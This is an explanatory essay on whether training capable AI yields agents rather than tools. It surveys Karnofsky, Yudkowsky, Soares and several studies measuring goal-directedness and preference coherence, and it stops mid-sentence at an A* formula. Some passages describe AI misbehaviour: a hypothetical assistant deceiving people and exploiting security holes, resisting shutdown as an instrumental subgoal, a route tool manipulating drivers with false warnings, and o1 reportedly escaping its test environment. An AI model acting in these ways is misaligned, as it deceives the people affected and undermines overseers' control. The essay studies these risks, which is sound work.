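# Does Training Capable AI Systems Inevitably Produce Agents?

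## What a tool is, what an agent is, and what is claimed

Tool AI is a proposed kind of advanced artificial intelligence that works out answers and reports them to people, who decide what to do with them. Agent AI acts to bring about outcomes. AI safety researchers have disagreed since the early 2010s about whether a very capable system can remain a tool or whether training such a system inevitably produces an agent.

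The proposal dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such a machine would be an agent. The *Tool AI* entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

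### Display or execute

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program takes a start and a destination, scores many possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky wrote the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A.

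All the intelligence is in the calculation, which is the same for a tool and an agent. Karnofsky therefore argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can replace "execute" with "display" and keep the benefit. Nearly all existing software already worked that way. IBM's question-answering system Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outperforms people in every area, though he was "not highly confident" that intelligence can always be separated into these steps.

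Gathering information can itself be a risky action, and some of Karnofsky's critics thought this would make any tool more like an agent. He answered that the tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would improve the result, the tool reports what to collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it.

Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from "oracle AI", an older idea in which people confine a goal-driven machine and only let it answer questions, or build one whose goal is to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has neither kind of goal. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but its instructions contain no parameter that misleading output would increase.

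The phrase "which action would maximise P" is ambiguous, as a reader pointed out in the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument for discussion. The program might score an action by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what would happen if the program *printed* it, including how readers would react. Suppose a map program scores its outputs in the second way, by how soon the driver arrives. A false warning of ice on the scenic road could get the top score, because drivers who read it take the motorway. By displaying that warning, the program would manipulate its user even though it only ever displays text.

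Tools and agents are better defined by how they select their outputs than by whether those outputs go to a screen. An agent selects its outputs for their effects, to bring about some outcome. A tool computes and reports an answer without selecting it for the effects of reporting it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes and formalises a closely related definition, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were widened, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

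Agency also comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat it as a profile across seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, choosing among them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these to a small degree. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not usually count as an agent, since it takes no action beyond predicting. The degree to which a system uses its capabilities to reach a given outcome is usually called goal-directedness.

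### What an agent has reason to do

The distinction matters for safety because a system pursuing one goal can take harmful steps to reach it. Karnofsky returned to the subject years later in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited permission to pay from its user's bank account. The user asks for a great television at a great price. The assistant could then write to strangers, bargain with them, mislead them, and run code that exploits a security hole. It would not need malice or feelings to do any of this. A chess program sacrifices a bishop because the sacrifice leads towards checkmate, and the assistant could send a deceptive email as a result of the same sort of calculation.

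Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal, such as getting money, gaining access to computers, and staying switched on, since a system can't finish a task after it is shut down. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals, and an agent may acquire them even if nobody asked for them. They wouldn't help Google Maps, because no route scores better if the program keeps running or controls more servers.

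How strongly an agent would pursue such subgoals is less certain. Karnofsky accepts that a system can have unintended aims without being pushed to resist shutdown or gain control, and he calls this part of his argument less convincing than the rest. Much depends on how open-ended the goal is. An assistant with the standing task of making a company grow has much more to gain from running the following week than one whose task ends when the television arrives.

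### How a model is made

In 2012, Karnofsky was reasoning about software that programmers write line by line. Today's leading systems are trained instead, which bears directly on whether anyone can separate calculating from executing.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long arithmetic formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Ordinary code picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, and repeating these steps produces a paragraph.

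Most of what a model's weights encode comes from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in a huge, fixed collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. By the end, the model can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a forum argument. It is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

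In post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies, or ask people which of two replies they prefer, and adjust the model's weights accordingly. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In outcome-based training, the score depends on the output's effects, such as whether code runs or a customer is satisfied.

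A finished model still only produces text. To let it act, developers write a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

Only the scaffold contains a line like "execute A" that a programmer could find and replace. Nobody wrote the computation inside the weights, and it is hard to work out from the numbers. Karnofsky came to see this as a serious problem for his proposal. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a longer document from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, gives the reasons. Neural networks seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches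 its results. With reinforcement learning, it seemed that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also guessed in 2012 that AI experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had something like the tool argument in mind, but when he got to know the field he found nobody using it. He did not give up the idea, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

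### Weights, character, whole system

Suppose a traveller asks a language model to plan four days in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The model writes an itinerary with flights, a hotel and some museums, and the traveller books whatever looks good. Then a developer adds a scaffold that gives the model a browser and a payment card, and the traveller asks it to book the trip as well as plan it. Whether there is an agent here depends on which part of the system one examines.

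Viewed as a whole system, the version that only plans works like Google Maps and appears to be a tool, while the version that books is an agent. If a fare disappears, it tries another airline. If the hotel is full, it looks for another, and it stops once the confirmations are in. If it learned that the hotel site charged a fee for every search, it would search less, which is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for. Very little had to change to turn the planner into an agent. *AI may pursue goals* makes the general point that a good planning tool becomes an agent once someone tells it to keep coming up with actions that favour a goal and to execute them.

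The trained weights are the same file in both versions, so if nothing in them selected words for their effects before the payment card was connected, nothing in them does so now. But the model may have been an agent already. If post-training rewarded it for high customer ratings, the network may have learned to pick hotels by the rating the traveller is likely to give afterwards. In that case, the harmless-looking itinerary was already the output of an agent. We could not tell this from the itinerary alone, and would need evidence about the training or about what happens inside the network.

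Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained network is generally not an agent, because its weights are frozen and it would behave the same way even if its actions had different effects. They compare it to a thermostat, which would keep switching on a heater that someone had rebuilt to cool the room. The designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. So does a reinforcement-learning process together with the network it trains. Language models fit this account less neatly than game-playing networks do, because a frozen language model can produce a different plan without retraining when its input shows that the hotel site has changed.

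A simulated character is a speaker with apparent goals whose words a language model predicts. For example, the speaker of "I found you a cheaper flight on Tuesday" seems to be helpful and to want the trip to go well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the Lisbon example, the Assistant has the same apparent goal in both versions. The scaffold only adds consequences to its words, so that writing "book the 9.40 flight" spends money.

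A novelist can write a scheming character without scheming, so a character's goals don't settle whether the network playing it has goals of its own. *The persona selection model* describes a spectrum of views on this question. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own ends. At the other end, the network resembles a neutral operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant. A developer who wants to know what the system will pursue should study the character if the operating-system view is right, but if the shoggoth view is right, the character's good behavior is poor evidence about the network's own goals.

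Removing the scaffold turns the booking system back into one that only plans, but it does not remove any goals that training may have put into the weights. A proof that the weights contain no goals would not make the booking system a tool.

### Necessity, tendency, pressure

"Training capable systems produces agents" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for anyone hoping to avoid agents by design.

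The necessity claim is that no system can reach a given level of capability without pursuing goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, took this position in an essay that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes, writing that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". If he is right, designers can't make a system that capable safe by leaving out its goals. They can either stop below that level or build agents whose goals are safe. The claim has to specify a level because AlphaFold already does one difficult thing extremely well without being an agent in the usual sense. A single system that reached the specified level without pursuing goals would refute the claim.

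The tendency claim is that the usual training methods produce goal-pursuing systems, even if capable systems without goals are possible. Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI, now holds a version of this claim. He expects that trial-and-error training on increasingly ambitious tasks will produce systems best described as having aims, quite possibly aims nobody intended. The claim leaves room for designing systems without goals, and Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals of its own, is one such proposal. But a developer would have to depart from standard practice on purpose, perhaps with some loss of performance, and would need a way to check that the departure had worked.

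The pressure claim is that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* quotes the essayist Gwern, who holds this view and predicts that tool AIs will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents. The claim could be true even if no trained network had goals, since anyone with access to a capable model can write a scaffold. Strong sales of booking assistants would support the pressure claim but would be no evidence about whether the networks themselves have goals.

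If the pressure claim is true, a good design for a tool is not enough, and the problem becomes one of rules, security and agreement among developers. In 2012, people put an early form of this argument to Karnofsky, saying that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that developers in that much of a hurry were unlikely to stop and apply a theory of safe goals either, and that the appropriate measures would be ones that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

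## How goal-directedness is measured and whether it grows with capability

To test the tendency claim, researchers need a way to measure how strongly a trained system pursues a goal. Many start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can't follow its code, but she can predict that it will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it is trying to win. Assuming that a falling stone is trying to reach the ground, by contrast, adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The intentional stance is attractive for studying neural networks, whose internals are hard to interpret, because it doesn't require anyone to find the part of the system that corresponds to a goal.

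### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see the cheese and runs left or right. If it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score measures how much better we can predict its direction by assuming that it is after the cheese than by tossing a coin.

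The calculation begins with a utility function, which assigns a value to each result: +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues then work out what behaviour to expect from a mouse with this goal. They don't require perfect behaviour, since a clumsy mouse can also be after cheese. Instead, they consider every level of success the mouse could reach, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that still reaches it. This avoids further assumptions about the mouse, and it gives the method its name, since entropy is a measure of randomness. For a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is zero the mouse picks at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more reliably.

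The last step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare that prediction with a coin toss. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. For the 80% mouse, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and the coin toss scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ran at random would have zero.

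This measure comes in degrees, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding it that reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident. If the goal is unknown, researchers can search many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this for a recommendation system that might be changing its users' tastes in an unknown direction.

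They tried the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, even a perfect agent scored lower, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

A system's measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. A program that always prints "7" perfectly maximises a utility function that values printing "7", and a similar function can be constructed for any system that acts predictably. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. Researchers would have to consider effects beyond the text, such as whether readers buy a product. If the system is pursuing an outcome that they didn't include, its score can be misleadingly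 low.

### Separating effort from ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may often miss the cheese however hard it tries, which would lower its score on the measure above. If a more capable model scores higher merely because it is better at the task, goal-directedness rises with capability by definition, and we learn nothing from finding that it does.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability with this formula:

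goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (achievable performance − random performance)

Achievable performance is the best the model could do if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. The model measures blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower, but it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or two thirds. A weaker model that builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can manage, scores 1 even though its tower is shorter.

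The hard part is finding out what a model could achieve. In Everitt and colleagues' simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. The model can measure a block any number of times and average the results. Everitt and colleagues first had each model do nothing but estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is what the model could achieve.

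The study uses four main tasks. In the first, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower, which tests whether it gathers enough information. In the second, the model is told the heights in advance and must sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires thinking through some combinations. In the third, it must also stack the blocks, while random actions sometimes replace its own and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes appear in the status reports. The fourth combines measuring, planning and building.

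Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no main task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall may be noise.

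The models often measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking more. Everitt and colleagues found that the growing length of the text did not explain the drop. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the instructions urged it to "really go for it", but still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

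The more able models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at stacking blocks to order, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. The ranking of models by goal-directedness was much the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait of each model. The ranking was also broadly similar in a separate test where a tower keeps collapsing and the model can rebuild it or give up.

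So a model does not automatically use all its abilities on the task it has been given. This is weaker evidence about unintended goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that post-training may have taught models to be brief and finish quickly, and a model that measures each block only once could be pursuing that goal well. They also had to exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these kept inventing the simulated world's responses.

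### Looking for a map inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may be pursuing the exit only weakly, or it may have an inaccurate internal map of the maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by decoding the map from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI.

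The model received a text drawing of a grid with walls and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. The share of its steps that were optimal fell as grids got larger and had more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this if the goal's position guided the model's steps, rather than some habit like drifting to the right.

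Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps led towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

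By Dennett's standard, "it is trying to reach the goal square" is a good description of this model because it predicts most of what the model does. Adding "and is drawn to keys" predicts a bit more. It is hard to tell from these runs whether the attraction to keys is a second goal or a leftover habit.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to recover the map. The probe is a small separate network that takes the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts what is on that square. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was less accurate on walls.

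They then compared each step the model took with the best step on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of steps were optimal on the decoded map. Of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, so a blurry map may explain many of the model's errors. Overall, however, more steps were optimal on the real grid, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurry map to one exact position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps matched the steps better than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make chance matches more likely.

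Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain limited information about the model's moves several steps ahead.

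A probe can find information that the model never uses. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. If the model uses the decoded map to choose its next step, its choice should change. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. It is still unproven that the model acts on the decoded map.

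### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from a system's behaviour or internals.

Their main objection to behavioural measures is that many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may plan to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always describe a goal more specifically, and the behaviour need not determine how specific the description should be.

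They also object that the mathematics assumes a single agent in a passive world. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the causal diagrams behind MacDermott and colleagues' score no longer work. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical problem for measuring language models, which often interact with people and sometimes with other models.

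Goals are also hard to measure by looking inside a system, because two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has only learned to look for something yellow may still be directed towards cheese if cheese is the yellow thing in its maze. In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

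On Rajcic and Søgaard's account, neither a chatbot's statement that it doesn't want to be switched off nor the weights that produced it could settle whether the chatbot really has that goal. Developers can still test the narrower question of whether it acts to prevent a shutdown, and under which conditions. Changing the situation rules out some descriptions of a goal, even if it never leaves just one. If a mouse ignores bread and follows cheese to a new corner, "any food" becomes a worse description of its goal.

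The experiment with 1,000 networks provides little evidence about language models. Its classifiers used raw weights, which can differ a lot between networks that behave alike, whereas Arghal and colleagues used activations recorded during a task and located the goal square fairly well. But the prompt already marked that square, so finding its position in the activations does not explain why the model moves toward it, or what the model would move toward without instructions.

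Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching systems in realistic simulations. They conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, which is close to Dennett's own view. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat their score as evidence that depends on the chosen outcomes.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

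In the experiments with blocks and grids, the researchers chose the goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked instead for the models' own preferences, and reported that these become more coherent as models grow. Coherence matters because, in decision theory, anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences can be described as maximising a utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In one, the model receives a pet parrot; in another, AI systems gain the legal right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

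P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and the two variances add up to one, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. Circular preferences, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, while random choices would produce 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

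GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings than smaller ones to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

A system can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal, though. Google Maps ranks routes consistently but does nothing to bring any of them about. A language model might rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them, and a larger model would do this more consistently just because it interprets the descriptions more accurately. The museum question comes a little closer to action, but a model that names a painting is still only answering a question.

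There is also reason to doubt that models' preferences are consistent. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that coherent values should carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, changing one relevant property at a time. If a model prefers the middle version to some rival outcome, it should also prefer the better versions to that rival.

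After discarding versions with an unclear order, they had 100 of these ladders. They compared every rung with 30 rival outcomes, 20 times each. A model passes a comparison if its preference for the ladder's outcome never drops as the outcome improves. The pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family were as follows.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
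| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and turning on reasoning helped more than moving to a bigger model. Ajavi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is very strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. But a model that gives the same answer on every rung passes. Other language models wrote the ladders and checked their order, so a failure can partly reflect disagreement with those models. Three models from one family can't establish how coherence relates to scale in general, but these results show that the trend Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't hold under every reasonable test.

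### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Even perfectly stable preferences would matter little for safety if they affected only a model's questionnaire answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether preferences affect other behavior by offering models outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman began by repeating the preference test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting, so by this standard the preferences were highly coherent. Even the small Qwen3.5 9B reached 93.6%, close to the 95.6% of Qwen3.6 Plus.

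The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcomes they would fund.

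Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their entries won 76.8% of the time when they were simply told to try hard. They also took the sponsor into account. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor.

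That last result suggests that the models may not be indifferent to consequences. A model that writes a worse essay so that a harmful project loses its funding would be choosing an output for its effects, as an agent does. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the poorer work may be a milder form of refusal triggered by the topic. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a coherent ranking of outcomes need not work as an incentive, at least in writing tasks like these.

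Both this study and Ajavi and colleagues' appeared in June 2026, so neither covers the stronger models that companies have released since then.

### Errors on longer and harder tasks

Another way to look for goals is to examine how models fail. A model's errors should follow a consistent pattern if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, and vary if it has no stable goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses this difference to investigate which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve.

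They divided a model's error into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its squared error is 16 and its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

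Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so they also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

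The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistency (variance).

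Hägele and colleagues predict from this that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the tendency claim is less plausible, at least in the version where capable systems come to pursue unintended goals consistently over long tasks.

The measure has some weaknesses as a test of that claim. Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 0.4. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 0.67, though its variance is half as large. Larger models also made fewer errors overall in these experiments, and a system that rarely fails could pursue a goal quite effectively even if its few failures were random.

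The measure also doesn't separate goals from ability, which Everitt and colleagues' formula tries to do. A student who badly wants to pass an exam but doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, making her errors incoherent even though her goal is stable.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. Developers can also build in checks and retries, but they can't average away an irreversible action. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This fits with Ajavi and colleagues' finding that preferences are more coherent when reasoning is on. A larger budget seems to help a model correct itself, but an unusually long attempt under the same budget is often a sign that the model is struggling.

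Most importantly, these tasks gave the models little reason to learn a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what developers wanted on such tasks. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. More capable models should get better at meeting the objective, which shrinks the variance and the first gap but not the second. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of it would come to cause most of the errors.

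## Whether solving hard problems requires having goals

Measurements of existing models can't settle the necessity claim, because it also covers systems nobody has built yet. People who hold it argue instead from what any system would need in order to solve a hard problem.

### Steering around obstacles

In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that doing well at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same property. For example, a system that has to get a bridge built might find that the steel arrives late, a survey is wrong, and the river floods the site. No initial plan covers all of this, so the system will finish the bridge only if, after each surprise, it finds another way to the same result.

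Soares defines wanting by behaviour alone. In his sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this standard a chess program wants to win, since it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Soares acknowledges that his definition makes the link between long tasks and wanting nearly a tautology.

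He offers less argument for a further claim on which more depends, that a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to reach. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and who later invented contraception. Similarly, training on long tasks might produce a system that pursues various things that merely accompanied success in training. If its developers then tried to switch it off, they would be another obstacle to getting those things.

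Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems tend to become more driven, because longer tasks demand more initiative. They point to METR, an organisation that has found exponential growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They also cite OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a good example of removing an obstacle, but o1 was still working on the task it had been given. Their claim about what systems "tend" to become is also only the tendency claim, which allows for a capable system that remains a tool.

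Chess programs show how narrow wanting in Soares's sense can be. They have long been stronger than any human player, but they don't look for other computers to help them calculate further ahead, because they consider only moves on the board. A bridge-building system couldn't be limited in this way, since it has to know about suppliers, money and the people who could cancel the project. Its limits would have to come from what it pursues. It might be persistent about one bridge, within a budget and a deadline, and have no preference about what happens afterwards. Such a system would still have some reason to avoid a shutdown before the bridge was finished. But Soares's argument only requires the target to last as long as the task does. Showing that the system would carry the same target into every other situation takes a further argument.

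The persistence can also come from outside the network. When a road closes, Google Maps computes a new route, but the driver is the one who still wants to arrive. An engineer could use a model similarly, describing each setback and asking what to do next. A software scaffold could do the engineer's part by repeatedly calling the model with a reminder that the bridge isn't finished. Either system as a whole wants the bridge in Soares's sense, though the model's weights need not contain any lasting goal. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 often failed to use their full abilities even on a short task with an explicit goal, so the networks themselves were not especially persistent.

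The engineer still needs good answers. For the advice to work in an unpredictable world, the model has to search for plans that survive many possible setbacks. Yudkowsky thought this search was dangerous even if a person carried out the plans.

### The danger of a powerful search

Karnofsky's sketch of a tool scored every possible action. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that planning programs don't work this way, since even Google Maps doesn't check every route.

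A mapping program might instead use a standard method called A* search. It gives each junction a score,

f = g + h,

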